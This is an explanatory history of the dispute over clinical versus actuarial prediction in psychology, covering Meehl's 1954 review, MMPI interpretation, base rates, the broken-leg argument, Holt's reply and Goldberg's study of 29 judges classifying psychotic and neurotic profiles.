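# Clinicians and computers in clinical assessment since the 1960s: the dispute over judgement, formulas and automated diagnosis

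## What is being compared: clinical, actuarial and automated judgement

Clinical assessment means finding out what is wrong with a patient and what is likely to happen next. A psychiatrist decides whether a new admission is psychotic; a psychologist describes someone's personality from a test; a surgeon decides whether abdominal pain calls for an operation. Traditionally, an experienced person has done this by judging the facts. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practised psychotherapy, published a book arguing that a formula usually predicts at least as well as a clinician. From the early 1960s, computers made such formulas, and other kinds of rule, easy to apply. Clinicians, test specialists and programmers have argued ever since over how much of the diagnostician's work computers should do.

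### Gathering facts and combining them

An assessment has two stages. Somebody gathers facts, by interviewing the patient, giving a test or reading the file, and then somebody combines them into a diagnosis or a prediction. The dispute is about the second stage. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of combining the facts. In the clinical method, a person weighs them in his or her head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues at a case conference. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, always turns the same facts into the same answer.

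The facts that a formula combines need not be numbers or come from a machine. Grove and Meehl describe an early study, published by Wittman in 1941, that used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would fare after electroshock therapy. Raters filled in the scale from the social history and the psychiatric examination. Some items were nearly objective, such as the duration of the psychosis. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The raters used their judgement to supply these facts, and only the weighting and adding were mechanical.

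Meehl was willing to leave much of the work of gathering information to people. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) wrote that a machine can remember and can think routinely, but it cannot "spontaneously notice what is ...". A therapist who hears a connection between two images in a dream is following rules that nobody yet knows how to write down, and a computer without those rules would do worse. But he thought this advantage disappeared once the input had been sorted into categories, as questionnaire answers have been. He was conceding a lot to clinicians, because noticing is much of what they value in their own skill, and comparisons that use presorted data don't test it.

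### The MMPI

The best-known source of presorted data was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, a questionnaire that the psychologist Starke Hathaway and the neurologist J. C. McKinley introduced in 1940. It describes a person with what Meehl called 13 two-digit numbers. All the data are collected before anyone interprets them, so the test was well suited to comparing clinicians with formulas.

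Earlier inventories relied on their makers' sense of how a disturbed person would answer, which was often wrong. When Landis and Katz checked one of them in 1934, 43% of normal people reported daydreaming frequently, compared with 40% of neurotic patients. Hathaway and McKinley relied on patients' answers instead. According to the textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, they collected more than 1,000 statements, cut them to 504, and kept a statement for a scale only if patients with the relevant diagnosis answered it differently from normal people. For the hypochondriasis scale, they compared 50 patients with 724 friends and relatives of patients at the university's hospitals in Minneapolis. They did not mind why a statement separated the groups. *Historical highlights on the empirical method underlying the MMPI/MMPI-2/MMPI-A* (Butcher, 2020) reports that they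 wanted evidence that each item was useful before they put it into a scale.

The standard form had 566 statements to mark true or false. Three validity scales show how the person approached the test, and ten clinical scales cover different kinds of disturbance. The meanings below condense a longer list in *The Validity of Computer-Based Test Interpretations of the MMPI* (Eyde, Kowal and Fishburne, 1991).

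| Scale | Name | What a high score may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| L | Lie | Dishonest answers meant to make a good impression |
| F | Infrequency | An invalid test, or severe disturbance |
| K | Correction | Defensiveness |
| 1 (Hs) | Hypochondriasis | Excessive concern with the body |
| 2 (D) | Depression | Low mood, pessimism |
| 3 (Hy) | Hysteria | Physical symptoms without a physical cause |
| 4 (Pd) | Psychopathic Deviate | Rebelliousness, impulsiveness |
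| 5 (Mf) | Masculinity-Femininity | Interests at odds with the sex roles of the time |
| 6 (Pa) | Paranoia | Suspicion, resentment, sometimes open psychosis |
| 7 (Pt) | Psychasthenia | Anxiety, obsessive worry |
| 8 (Sc) | Schizophrenia | Withdrawal, possibly disordered thinking |
| 9 (Ma) | Hypomania | Overactivity, impulsiveness |
| 0 (Si) | Social Introversion | Shyness |

The scales have different lengths, so raw scores do not compare. A T-score puts them on one footing:

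T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − comparison group's mean) / (comparison group's standard deviation)

An average member of the comparison group therefore scores 50 on every scale. Clinicians usually treat a score of 70 on a clinical scale, two standard deviations above the mean, as the threshold for possible disturbance. The comparison group consisted of white adults from Minnesota whom the test's makers had examined before the Second World War, so for decades a "normal" score meant normal compared with that group.

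Interpreters read the 13 scores together as a profile, starting with the validity scales. If the person seems to have answered straightforwardly, they often turn to the two highest clinical scales, which form a two-point code. A 2/7 (depression and psychasthenia) usually gets the same reading as a 7/2. Some patterns have stricter definitions. In Meehl's definition of the "conversion V", hypochondriasis and hysteria are both 70 or higher, depression is at least one standard deviation below them, and the remaining clinical scales are 70 or lower, with further limits on the validity scales. A clinician can see the V at a glance, but a clerk could also find it by measuring the profile with a ruler.

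### Where the rules come from

A mechanical procedure can apply rules that rest only on someone's opinion, so the origin of the rules matters as much as their automatic application. An actuarial method, also called statistical prediction, takes its rules from recorded links between people's test data and facts about them from outside the test. Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity In Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, gives the example of a program that David Lachar built for a children's questionnaire, the Personality Inventory for Children. Lachar collected descriptions of 431 children and adolescents from parents, teachers and clinicians and tabulated them against the test scores. About 39% of the children disliked school, but the figure was 28% among those with T-scores below 60 on the delinquency scale and 70% among those above 120. The resulting rule attributes a dislike of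 school to children who score above 89, and readers can check it against the table.

One MMPI program for screening job applicants has a rule that produces the comment that a person "may keep problems to himself too much" if L and K are both higher than F, F is under 55, four of the clinical scales are under 65, and at least one of several further conditions holds, such as a hysteria score above 69. Moreland did not count this program as actuarial, although its rule looks more scientific than Lachar's single cutoff. The only commercial interpretation programs he counted as actuarial were Lachar's and one for a marital questionnaire. In most programs, an expert chose the statements and the rules for assigning them, using published research where it existed and experience where it did not. Such programs are automated clinical programs. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that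 putting a clinician's opinion into a computer automates the opinion but does not make it actuarial.

One practical reason to write programs this way was that actuarial rules for the MMPI left most profiles unclassified, while clinics wanted a report on every patient. Raymond Fowler, who wrote one of the early programs, defended the "automated clinician" as a stopgap "until the actuary comes". Unlike a human clinician, such a program does not tire and applies its rules the same way every time. But if a rule is wrong, the program repeats the error with every patient the rule applies to. Actuarial rules can fail too, because statistical links found in one clinic may not hold in another with different patients.

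An actuarial method does not require a computer. In 1956 Meehl imagined a clerk-typist on $230 a month looking up each profile in a "cookbook" of descriptions, which would have been a fully actuarial method. The terms still matter when reading the evidence, because Grove and Meehl define mechanical prediction broadly enough to include regression equations, simple tallies and any computer program with exactly reproducible output, whether or not its rules were derived from outcomes. Evidence that mechanical prediction in this sense outperforms clinical judgement gives some support to programs written by experts, but it does not show that a particular program's rules are sound.

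### Marking a judgement right or wrong

To say which method is more accurate, a researcher needs a criterion, which is the outcome or diagnosis against which judgements are checked. Some criteria are fairly objective, such as whether a parolee returns to prison. In psychiatry the criterion is usually another clinician's judgement, which can bias the comparison if that clinician has seen the evidence being tested. If a psychiatrist reads a patient's MMPI results before settling the diagnosis, and a researcher then uses that diagnosis to check the MMPI, the two will agree partly because the MMPI influenced the diagnosis. Psychologists call this criterion contamination.

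Contamination can also favour the clinicians. In Wittman's study, the hospital staff predicted each patient's response to electroshock at one conference, and a staff meeting judged the result after treatment. Grove and Meehl infer that the early predictions probably influenced the later judgements and so inflated the psychiatrists' score. The scale still did better, correctly classifying 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. Researchers can prevent contamination by keeping the evidence used for prediction separate from the criterion. In a thesis study that Meehl reports, Charles Halbower used therapists' descriptions of their patients as the criterion and withheld the MMPI results from those therapists.

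Agreement among clinicians is a poor test of whether an interpretation is correct. Moreland cites experiments in which clinicians agreed on what a test score meant although the supposed link between score and symptom did not exist. A program that reproduces the standard reading of a profile may therefore be repeating a shared mistake, in which case a program that gives a different reading may be right.

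Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. The hit rate is the percentage of cases that a method classifies correctly. The validity coefficient is the correlation between a set of judgements and the criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It suits ratings and predictions that come in degrees. Grove and Meehl put both measures on a common scale to compare studies. The gap between hit rates of 50% and 60% is about as large on that scale as the gap between correlations of .50 and .57.

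Formulas also need a check that clinicians mostly do not, called cross-validation, which means testing the formula on cases that were not used to build it. A researcher who picks the weights that best fit one group of patients also fits some chance features of that group, so the formula will look more accurate on those patients than on new ones. Simple rules lose less accuracy on new cases. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted outcomes for about 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were present, without fitting any weights, and Grove and Meehl consider the likely loss on new cases negligible.

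### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison needs fresh cases and an uncontaminated criterion. Grove and Meehl add that both methods must judge the same people, since one may otherwise have easier patients, and that neither may skip the hard cases. In Burgess's study, the prison psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of the parolees undecided while the tally covered everyone, so the psychiatrists' hit rate is not comparable with the tally's.

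The clinician and the formula should also have the same data, but Grove and Meehl allow one exception. They accept studies in which the clinician had all the formula's data and more, as was the case in most of the research they found. They reason that any bias from the extra information favours the clinician. If the clinician does better, the extra information may explain the result, but it cannot explain why a clinician only matches the formula or does worse. This assumes that additional facts do no harm, and they might, since an interview can distract. But a clinician misled by true information has combined it badly, and the comparison is meant to test how well each method combines information.

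What these conditions cannot settle is whether the formula's data were the right data to collect. A fair comparison starts after that choice.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition in question. Meehl used high-school algebra to show that the base rate can make a reasonably good test worse than no test.

In Meehl's example, one patient in ten has brain damage, and a test detects 80% of those patients but wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, the test correctly flags 80 of the 100 with brain damage and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 without it. About 37% of the 215 positive findings are therefore correct, so a psychologist who writes "brain damage present" after each one will be wrong more often than right.

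In general, a positive finding is more likely right than wrong only if

P × p₁ > (1 − P) × p₂

where P is the base rate, p₁ the share of true cases that the test detects and p₂ the share of other people that it wrongly flags. With these figures the base rate would have to exceed about 16%. The same test could mislead in a general clinic and do well on a neurological ward. Nor is it worthless in the clinic: a patient with a positive result is nearly four times as likely to be damaged as the average patient, which is a good reason to look further and a bad reason to write down a diagnosis.

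Meehl's next example is a sign that correctly identifies 85% of psychotic patients but also wrongly flags 15% of the others, again where 10% of patients have the condition. Per 1,000 patients, it misses 15 who are psychotic and mislabels 135 who are not, making 150 errors. A psychologist who ignored the sign and called nobody psychotic would make 100. Using the sign therefore raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, even though it is valid in the ordinary sense.

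No hospital could run on the policy of calling nobody psychotic. Meehl's arithmetic counts both kinds of error as equally bad, and he noted that this may not hold in diagnosis. If missing a psychotic patient is more than about 1.6 times as bad as mislabelling someone else, using the sign is better than that policy. Someone has to judge how much worse a missed case is, because the test does not measure this.

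An improved test can still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a revised index of schizophrenia catches an additional 20% of schizophrenic patients and wrongly flags an additional 5% of the rest. In a clinic where a tenth of the patients are schizophrenic, that means 20 more correct detections and 45 more false alarms per 1,000 patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955) set out the inequalities more fully in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A statement that is true of nearly every patient will nearly always be correct without any test, which is the basis of what Meehl named the Barnum effect.

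Base rates also suggest one way in which a formula might beat a clinician who has the same information. Meehl illustrates this with made-up numbers. On an eleven-step scale, therapists rate the word "depressed" at seven for their average patient and at five for patients whose MMPI shows the conversion V. An actuarial table gives five for a patient with the V. A clinician who sees the V correctly recalls that such patients are less depressed than most, but guesses three. His error of two steps is as large as that of a colleague who ignores the test and guesses the average of seven.

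## Meehl's 1954 review and the clinicians' reply

Meehl had loyalties on both sides of the argument. According to the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Freud's school drew him to psychology while he was in high school, and he then trained at Minnesota under strict behaviourists who opposed Freud and insisted on statistics. In 1947 he gave the lectures that became *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and he had trouble finding a publisher before the book came out in 1954. The biographical note in Meehl's *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973) mentions that he listed himself in the Yellow Pages, and that as department chairman he would hire only practitioners to teach clinical courses. Looking back on the book in 1956, Meehl wrote that theory and his own experience as a psychotherapist had convinced him that clinicians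 have certain unique powers, but he doubted that these would show in prediction.

Meehl's book compares how accurately a formula and a clinician can predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur, given a fixed set of facts about a person. Much of the book analyses how clinicians reach their conclusions, and one chapter reviews the studies that had tried both methods. According to the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 of these studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

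### Parole, college grades and electroshock

The oldest of the studies was Burgess's 1928 tally for Illinois parolees. Its 21 factors included a man's age, his offence, his father's nationality and the size of his community. The crude total worked well at the extremes. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

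Burgess also had predictions from prison psychiatrists. The figures below show how often each kind of prediction proved right.

| Source of prediction | Predicted success, right | Predicted failure, right |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, in Meehl's 1954 account | 76% | 69% |
| Tally, in Recht's account | 86% | 51% |

Besides the tally's hit rates, the accounts disagree on the numbers of parolees and psychiatrists. Meehl's book gave the number of parolees as 1,000, and Recht repeats that figure. Grove and Meehl correct it to 3,000, explaining that the error arose because three prisons each supplied 1,000 cases. They also mention three psychiatrists, while the book and Recht mention two. None of these accounts gives hit rates for a third psychiatrist, so two is the safer number for the comparison itself.

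The two rows for the tally may both be right. In Recht's version, Burgess predicted success for men with at least ten favourable factors. A stricter cutoff makes predictions of success right more often and predictions of failure right less often. The two rows differ in this way, so the accounts may have used different cutoffs. The cutoff also affects how the psychiatrists compare with the tally. In Meehl's version they are slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In Recht's version neither psychiatrist beats the tally on either prediction, although the second ties with it on failures. In both versions, the psychiatrists had the advantage of setting doubtful cases aside.

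In Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades, the clinicians had much more information. The subjects were 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college at the University of Minnesota in autumn 1939. A clerk entered each student's high-school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five university counsellors, four with doctorates, predicted the same students' grades on an eight-point scale. They had the clerk's two numbers, results from further aptitude and achievement tests, a personality inventory and a vocational interest test, an eight-page form about the student's life, and notes from a preliminary interviewer. The counsellor making each prediction also interviewed the student.

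At the end of the first term, the counsellors' predictions correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's, while the equation's predictions correlated .45 and .70. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant and put it at 8% of the variance in grades (.45² − .35² = .08). The book's reading is more cautious, because with only 73 men, a gap of that size could easily be chance unless the two sets of predictions were nearly identical. On either reading, the interview and extra paperwork did not measurably improve accuracy.

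Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy has the widest gap of the three. She set the weights for her 30-item scale by judgement, based on earlier studies. Grove and Meehl took the hit rates from a graph in her report.

| Outcome of treatment | Scale correct | Psychiatrists correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 90% | 52% | 56 |
| Much improved | 86% | 41% | 66 |
| Improved | 75% | 36% | 51 |
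| Slightly improved | 46% | 34% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 85% | 49% | 139 |

Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The scale was weakest on patients who improved slightly, a category that is hard to tell from its neighbours. Many of the scale's items were psychiatric impressions, so the study doesn't fit a view of the dispute as people against numbers. The hospital's staff could evidently see things in their patients that bore on recovery, but they combined them badly.

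Meehl did not think such studies settled the matter. In passages that Pollock quotes, Meehl complained that the clinician in this research was "a shadowy figure" whose skill and training the reader usually could not judge, and he saw no reason to take the guesses of an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician as a fair sample of clinical judgement. Only five studies reported results for individual clinicians, so a few excellent clinicians might have gone unnoticed. Some of the equations had not been tested on new cases. Nearly all the studies predicted one of three outcomes: success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought Sarbin's sweeping conclusion in favour of statistics was premature.

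In 1955 the statistician Quinn McNemar showed that the only study Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour, by Hovey and Stauffacher, relied on inflated statistics. Grove and Meehl count the study as a tie.

### Allport's objection

Some psychologists thought the comparisons were misconceived whatever their results. Gordon Allport, a leading theorist of personality, had made this argument in 1942. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport held that the delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that anyone who knew all the causes could say which. "Psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial," he wrote, in a passage that Meehl quoted in his book.

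Meehl accepted that every case is unique but denied that this makes group figures irrelevant to individuals. In a later article, Grove and Meehl explain why with the example of a prisoner forced to choose one of two revolvers and fire it at himself once. One revolver has five loaded chambers and one empty, and the other has one loaded and five empty. The prisoner will either die or survive, with no further trials to average over, but he would still be foolish to say that the odds did not matter. Grove and Meehl make the same point about a patient whose physician recommends an operation. If the patient asks how often it succeeds and the physician answers that every patient is unique and percentages make no difference, the patient has reason to be annoyed.

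In 1952 the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill had turned the objection that every patient is unique against clinicians themselves. If so, he argued, a doctor cannot base treatment on what happened to other patients, and "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". Hill pointed out that doctors choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, whether in two or three cases or in twenty. A doctor who does this is already using group frequencies, from a small and poorly recorded sample.

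Hill's argument works against clinicians who rely on experience, but it is weaker against one who claims to have worked out what drives this particular patient and to predict from that, which is closer to what Allport had in mind. Grove and Meehl answer that predicting from causes takes a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to the facts the theory requires, and accurate ways of measuring them. Psychologists have none of these, unlike astronomers, who have all three. Nobody who has to decide about the delinquent has complete knowledge, though Allport may be right that it would make the 80% irrelevant.

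Allport's objection raises a real difficulty. The same delinquent also belongs to other groups, such as boys of his age, first offenders, or boys with a job, and each has its own rate of reoffending, so it is unclear which rate to apply to him. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. It starts from the figure for white men of 75, rises when one adds a damaged heart valve, and falls again when one adds that he walks five miles a day and has quit smoking. Each figure is correct for its group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, and just ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. The article *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) describes Meehl's defence of applying group figures to individuals as not significantly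 improved upon since 1954. That may be so, but the defence shows only that some group's rate is better than none. Someone, usually whoever builds the table, still has to use judgement to choose the group.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, an equation predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives a professor a .84 probability of going this Friday. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the equation. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they might affect a good number of patients. A clinician who notices them could predict more accurately than the formula.

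Meehl answered that the exceptions need scoring too. A clinician who says that a patient is different has made a prediction, and someone can count how often such predictions come true. If the clinician is right less often than the table even when he feels surest, his feeling is no reason to set the table aside. Meehl concludes, "Always the actuary will have the final word." Recht objects that counting successes this way already favours statistical rules, since it measures both sides by their averages.

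Grove and Meehl turn the answer into arithmetic. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases on which they disagree. With two possible outcomes, one of them must be right in each of those cases, and

clinician's hit rate − formula's hit rate = d × (2h − 1)

where d is the share of all cases on which they disagree and h is the share of those disagreements that the clinician wins. If clinicians usually overruled the formula for good reasons, h would exceed one half and they would come out ahead overall. The studies show that they do not. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' exceptions tend to be wrong.

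That conclusion is a little too quick, as they go on to admit, because clinicians also disagree with formulas for other reasons. They may give the ordinary facts the wrong weights, or weigh them differently from one day to the next. In an invented example, the two methods disagree about 200 patients. In 30 of these cases the clinician has spotted something like a broken leg, and he is right 25 times. In the other 170 he has merely been inconsistent, and he is right 65 times. Overall he is right in 90 cases and the formula in 110, so it seems he should not override the formula. But a clinic that followed the formula except in those 30 cases would be right 130 times. The comparative studies cannot show whether real clinicians resemble this one, because they count all the disagreements together. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated them, and they called the question one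 of the most important in clinical psychology.

They doubted that many of the exceptions clinicians make are genuine. Anyone can see a hip cast and knows that a man wearing one will stay at home. But a parole board that decides a prisoner's new girlfriend will keep him out of trouble may be wrong about the relationship or its effect.

### What Meehl left to the clinician

In a 1957 article, "When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?", Meehl rejected many readers' view that his book proposed getting rid of clinicians. He answered that clinicians would mostly use their heads, since no formula exists for most of the questions they face. When a formula does exist and the clinician disagrees with it, Meehl wrote, the clinician should overrule it if the psychological situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

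Meehl also left clinicians the questions that have no fixed list of answers. A table can estimate whether a patient will recover, because the possible answers are known in advance, but it cannot produce the idea that a patient's headaches began when his brother moved away. Meehl granted that clinicians had a knack for noticing such connections. Once the idea had become a definite prediction, though, he wanted someone to check it against what happened.

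This division of labour gave clinicians a practical reason to accept formulas, since routine predictions took time away from work that only they could do. Meehl once added up the staff hours spent on a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital. He estimated that reaching a decision that way cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

### Holt's reply

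The psychologist Robert Holt gave the most developed defence of clinicians. He had helped run a large study of how to select doctors for psychiatric training at the Menninger Foundation in Kansas. In a 1958 article, "Clinical and statistical prediction: A reformulation and some new data", Holt argued that Meehl had isolated the last step of a long process. Before anyone can combine facts into a prediction, someone has to study what the outcome involves, work out which personal qualities bear on it, find or invent ways to measure them, and collect the data. Every step requires judgement, so a formula that beats a clinician at the last step may owe much of its success to clinicians who worked on the earlier ones.

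Holt then distinguished three ways of predicting. The pure actuary uses objective data and statistical rules throughout. The naive clinician guesses from whatever material is at hand, without having studied the outcome or checked that the material is relevant to it. The sophisticated clinician does the preparatory research, uses statistics wherever they help and tests the method on new cases, but still makes the final judgement in his head. Holt charged that the studies in Meehl's review had mostly compared careful statistics with naive clinical work. His new data came from the Menninger project, where judges who had studied what made a good psychiatric resident and worked with prepared guides did better than judges who relied on general impressions.

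The charge fits Wittman's study quite closely, since her scale drew on earlier research into prognosis while the psychiatrists gave their opinions at a conference. It fits Sarbin's less well, because his experienced counsellors had the familiar task of predicting the grades of students at their own university, although nothing suggests that they had ever kept a record of how accurate their predictions were. The statistical methods were not always good, either. Burgess only counted, and in the chapter that Pollock excerpts, Meehl notes that eight of the fifteen studies with several predictors set their weights by judgement or by some other inefficient method.

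Grove and Meehl answer the complaint about naive clinicians by saying that most practising clinicians are naive in this sense, because they seldom find out how their predictions turned out. Feedback has not helped much where researchers have tried it, as in Lewis Goldberg's study of MMPI judgements. They add that the complaint applies a double standard, because if clinicians may study their mistakes before the comparison, the statistician should be free to improve the formula too. This is a strong reply to anyone defending ordinary practice, but a weaker one to Holt, who was recommending a better kind of practice. The weakness in Holt's evidence is that careful clinicians may outdo careless ones and still do no better than an equation that uses the careful clinicians' ratings.

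One study in Meehl's book came close to that test. Skilled readers of case records rated several fairly complex factors from clients' first interviews, and a very crude index based on such ratings correlated .52 with later progress in a new sample of 47 clients. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not even agree with one another. Holt was therefore right that clinicians can make the measures a formula depends on, but the result does not support his wish to keep them in charge of the final step.

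Meehl could accept the first half of Holt's argument, since he had always separated the kind of data from the way of combining them. But the argument corrects a common misuse of his review, which is to treat the formulas' success in these comparisons as a reason to dismiss clinicians. A hospital that did so might lose the people who supplied the formulas' data. In the title of a 1970 article, Holt asked whether clinical psychology was worthwhile, and in 1978 and 1986 he was still arguing against the view that an actuarial procedure should be used whenever one was feasible.

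### "We use both"

Many practitioners said that clinical and statistical methods complement each other and that a sensible professional uses both. Grove and Meehl agree that the methods complement each other in research, where ideas come from patients as well as from tables, but deny that they can do so in a decision. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee, looking at the same file, predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit him and reject him. In most fields the two methods disagree about a sizable percentage of cases, and somebody then has to follow one or the other.

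The argument behind the joke is flawed because predictions often come in degrees. If a committee puts an applicant's chances at 40% and the equation gives 70%, the committee could settle on the average, 55%. Averaging is a good way to use both methods, and it might beat either alone if the committee knows something the equation leaves out. But an averaging rule is itself a mechanical method, with the committee's opinion as one of its inputs. A statistician could test it on past applicants to find out how much weight the opinion deserves, which may be none. Practitioners who say they use both usually mean only that they look at the formula's answer and then make up their own minds.

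R. S. Melton tested that looser arrangement in a study of college grades, which Meehl's book also covers. Fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction and could adjust it, their predictions tended to be slightly less accurate than the equation's, though the difference was only borderline significant. The actuarial table still helped the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the better ones when they had it.

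## Telling psychosis from neurosis: Goldberg's test of 29 judges

Most of the studies in Meehl's review concerned grades, parole or recovery, which could plausibly be predicted by adding up the favourable facts. In the mid-1950s Meehl set up a comparison on a task that clinicians considered their speciality. He asked them to sort psychiatric patients into psychotic and neurotic using only the patients' MMPI profiles. Psychosis meant a severe disorder, such as schizophrenia or mania, in which a person may lose touch with reality. Neurosis meant a milder disorder, usually marked by anxiety, low spirits or bodily complaints.

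Meehl chose this task because lore among MMPI interpreters held that the differences between psychotic and neurotic profiles were "highly configural in character" (quoted in Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man*, 1970). In other words, they lay in the pattern of the scores, so the meaning of one score depended on the others. A linear rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so ten extra points on a scale always change the total by the same amount. If the lore was right, a linear rule should do badly on this task.

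Meehl expected skilled clinicians to do better than a linear formula, and the formula to do better than trainees. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) reproduces the talk in which he made this prediction. He thought trainees more or less add up the scales, but weight them poorly and judge the same profile differently on different days. A linear formula would correct both faults. He thought experts had the same faults, but said "I expect the skilled cliniker to do still better", because their reading of the pattern would more than make up for them.

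### The judges and the rule

Meehl gathered the profiles of 861 men from seven hospitals and clinics across the United States. Staff there had diagnosed 47% of the men as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic. The judges were 29 clinical psychologists, 13 of them staff and 16 trainees. Each rated all 861 profiles on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, placing a fixed share on each step. They knew that every patient had one of the two diagnoses, but not how many had each or which profiles came from inpatients.

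Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and the Oregon Research Institute, then tried a large number of formulas on the same profiles. He derived them from other patients, a further 402 whose profiles Meehl and W. Grant Dahlstrom had collected, so the 861 were new cases for the formulas. In 1965 Goldberg reported that the best was a sum a clerk could do in a few seconds:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

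The letters stand for T-scores on the lie, paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia scales. A total of 45 or above indicates psychosis, and a lower total indicates neurosis.

An invented patient scores 53 on L, 68 on Pa, 76 on Sc, 62 on Hy and 79 on Pt. The rule adds the first three scores to get 197 and subtracts the sum of the other two, 141. The result is 56, which classifies him as psychotic. If his depression score is 82, the highest in the profile, his two-point code is 2/7, depression and worry, and an interpreter could easily judge him neurotic. The rule ignores the depression score. If his hysteria score had been 75 instead of 62, the result would have been 43 and the rule would have classified him as neurotic.

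Neither total is unusual. From the averages in Ganzach (1998), *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, the typical patient in this collection scores about 42, just under the cutoff. (The article prints the average for L as 5.06, evidently a slip for 50.6.)

The correlations in the same article help explain why such a simple sum works. Subtracting Pt helps even though Pt by itself hardly distinguishes the two groups (its correlation with psychosis is −.03). Pt and Sc have a correlation of .77, presumably because a very distressed patient scores high on both. Subtracting Pt removes much of this shared distress from Sc and leaves a score more specific to psychosis. Interpreters who compared the heights of those two scales were therefore using real information, but a linear rule can also use the difference between two scores.

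The plus sign for L is harder to explain. Some psychotic patients may hide their symptoms, which would raise their L scores. *A Validity Scale Sign Calling for Caution in the Interpretation of MMPIs* reports that the clinical scores of most defensive psychotic patients looked nonpsychotic to judges, although that study did not test Goldberg's rule.

### The result

The 29 psychologists classified 62% of the patients correctly on average, and the best of them classified 67% correctly. The rule got 70% right, three points more than the best psychologist. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53% of the time, so neither the psychologists nor the rule did very well.

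Hit rates may be a little unfair to judges who did not know how common psychosis was. Goldberg's 1970 article instead uses validity coefficients, which depend on how well a judge ranks the patients, not on a guess about the base rate. By that measure the rule reached .44, the best judge .39 and the average judge .28. The table shows that the settings differed a good deal. Its second column indicates whether the staff who made the diagnosis could have seen the patient's MMPI.

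| Setting | MMPI available to staff | Patients | Psychotic | Average judge | Goldberg rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unknown | 92 | 64% | .43 | .39 |
| B | No | 77 | 52% | .16 | .45 |
| C | Yes | 103 | 47% | .26 | .42 |
| D | No | 42 | 52% | .15 | .46 |
| E | No | 181 | 50% | .20 | .27 |
| F | Yes | 166 | 43% | .20 | .42 |
| G | Yes | 200 | 37% | .43 | .56 |
| All | | 861 | 47% | .28 | .44 |

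Criterion contamination is a concern because staff had access to the MMPI for more than half of the patients. If they read profiles as Meehl's judges did, the judges earned credit for agreeing with colleagues. But the rule also beat the average judge in all three settings where staff had no MMPI results, by a wide margin in two of them, so contamination cannot account for its success. The average judge beat the rule only in setting A, where nobody knows whether the diagnoses were contaminated. The best judge beat it in settings A, C and E.

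Meehl's prediction about experts failed. Ganzach's 1997 paper finds that the staff psychologists used patterns more than the trainees did, giving extra weight to whichever scales looked most pathological. Yet the average correlation with the diagnosis was .285 for staff and .281 for trainees, so using patterns more gave the staff no measurable advantage.

The experts might have misread patterns that were there, so Goldberg and others spent a decade looking for a configural formula that would do better. *The search for configural relationships in personality assessment* (Goldberg, 1969) describes their trials of typologies of profiles, Bayesian methods and the Perceptron, an early neural network, among other techniques. None improved on a simple linear function when tested on new cases.

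### Practice, and a look at the rule's answer

Goldberg's judges also got feedback that clinicians seldom get in ordinary practice. According to Dawes, Faust and Meehl in 1989, the judges received new profiles together with the correct diagnoses and eventually made about 4,000 practice judgements, but they still did not perform as well as the rule.

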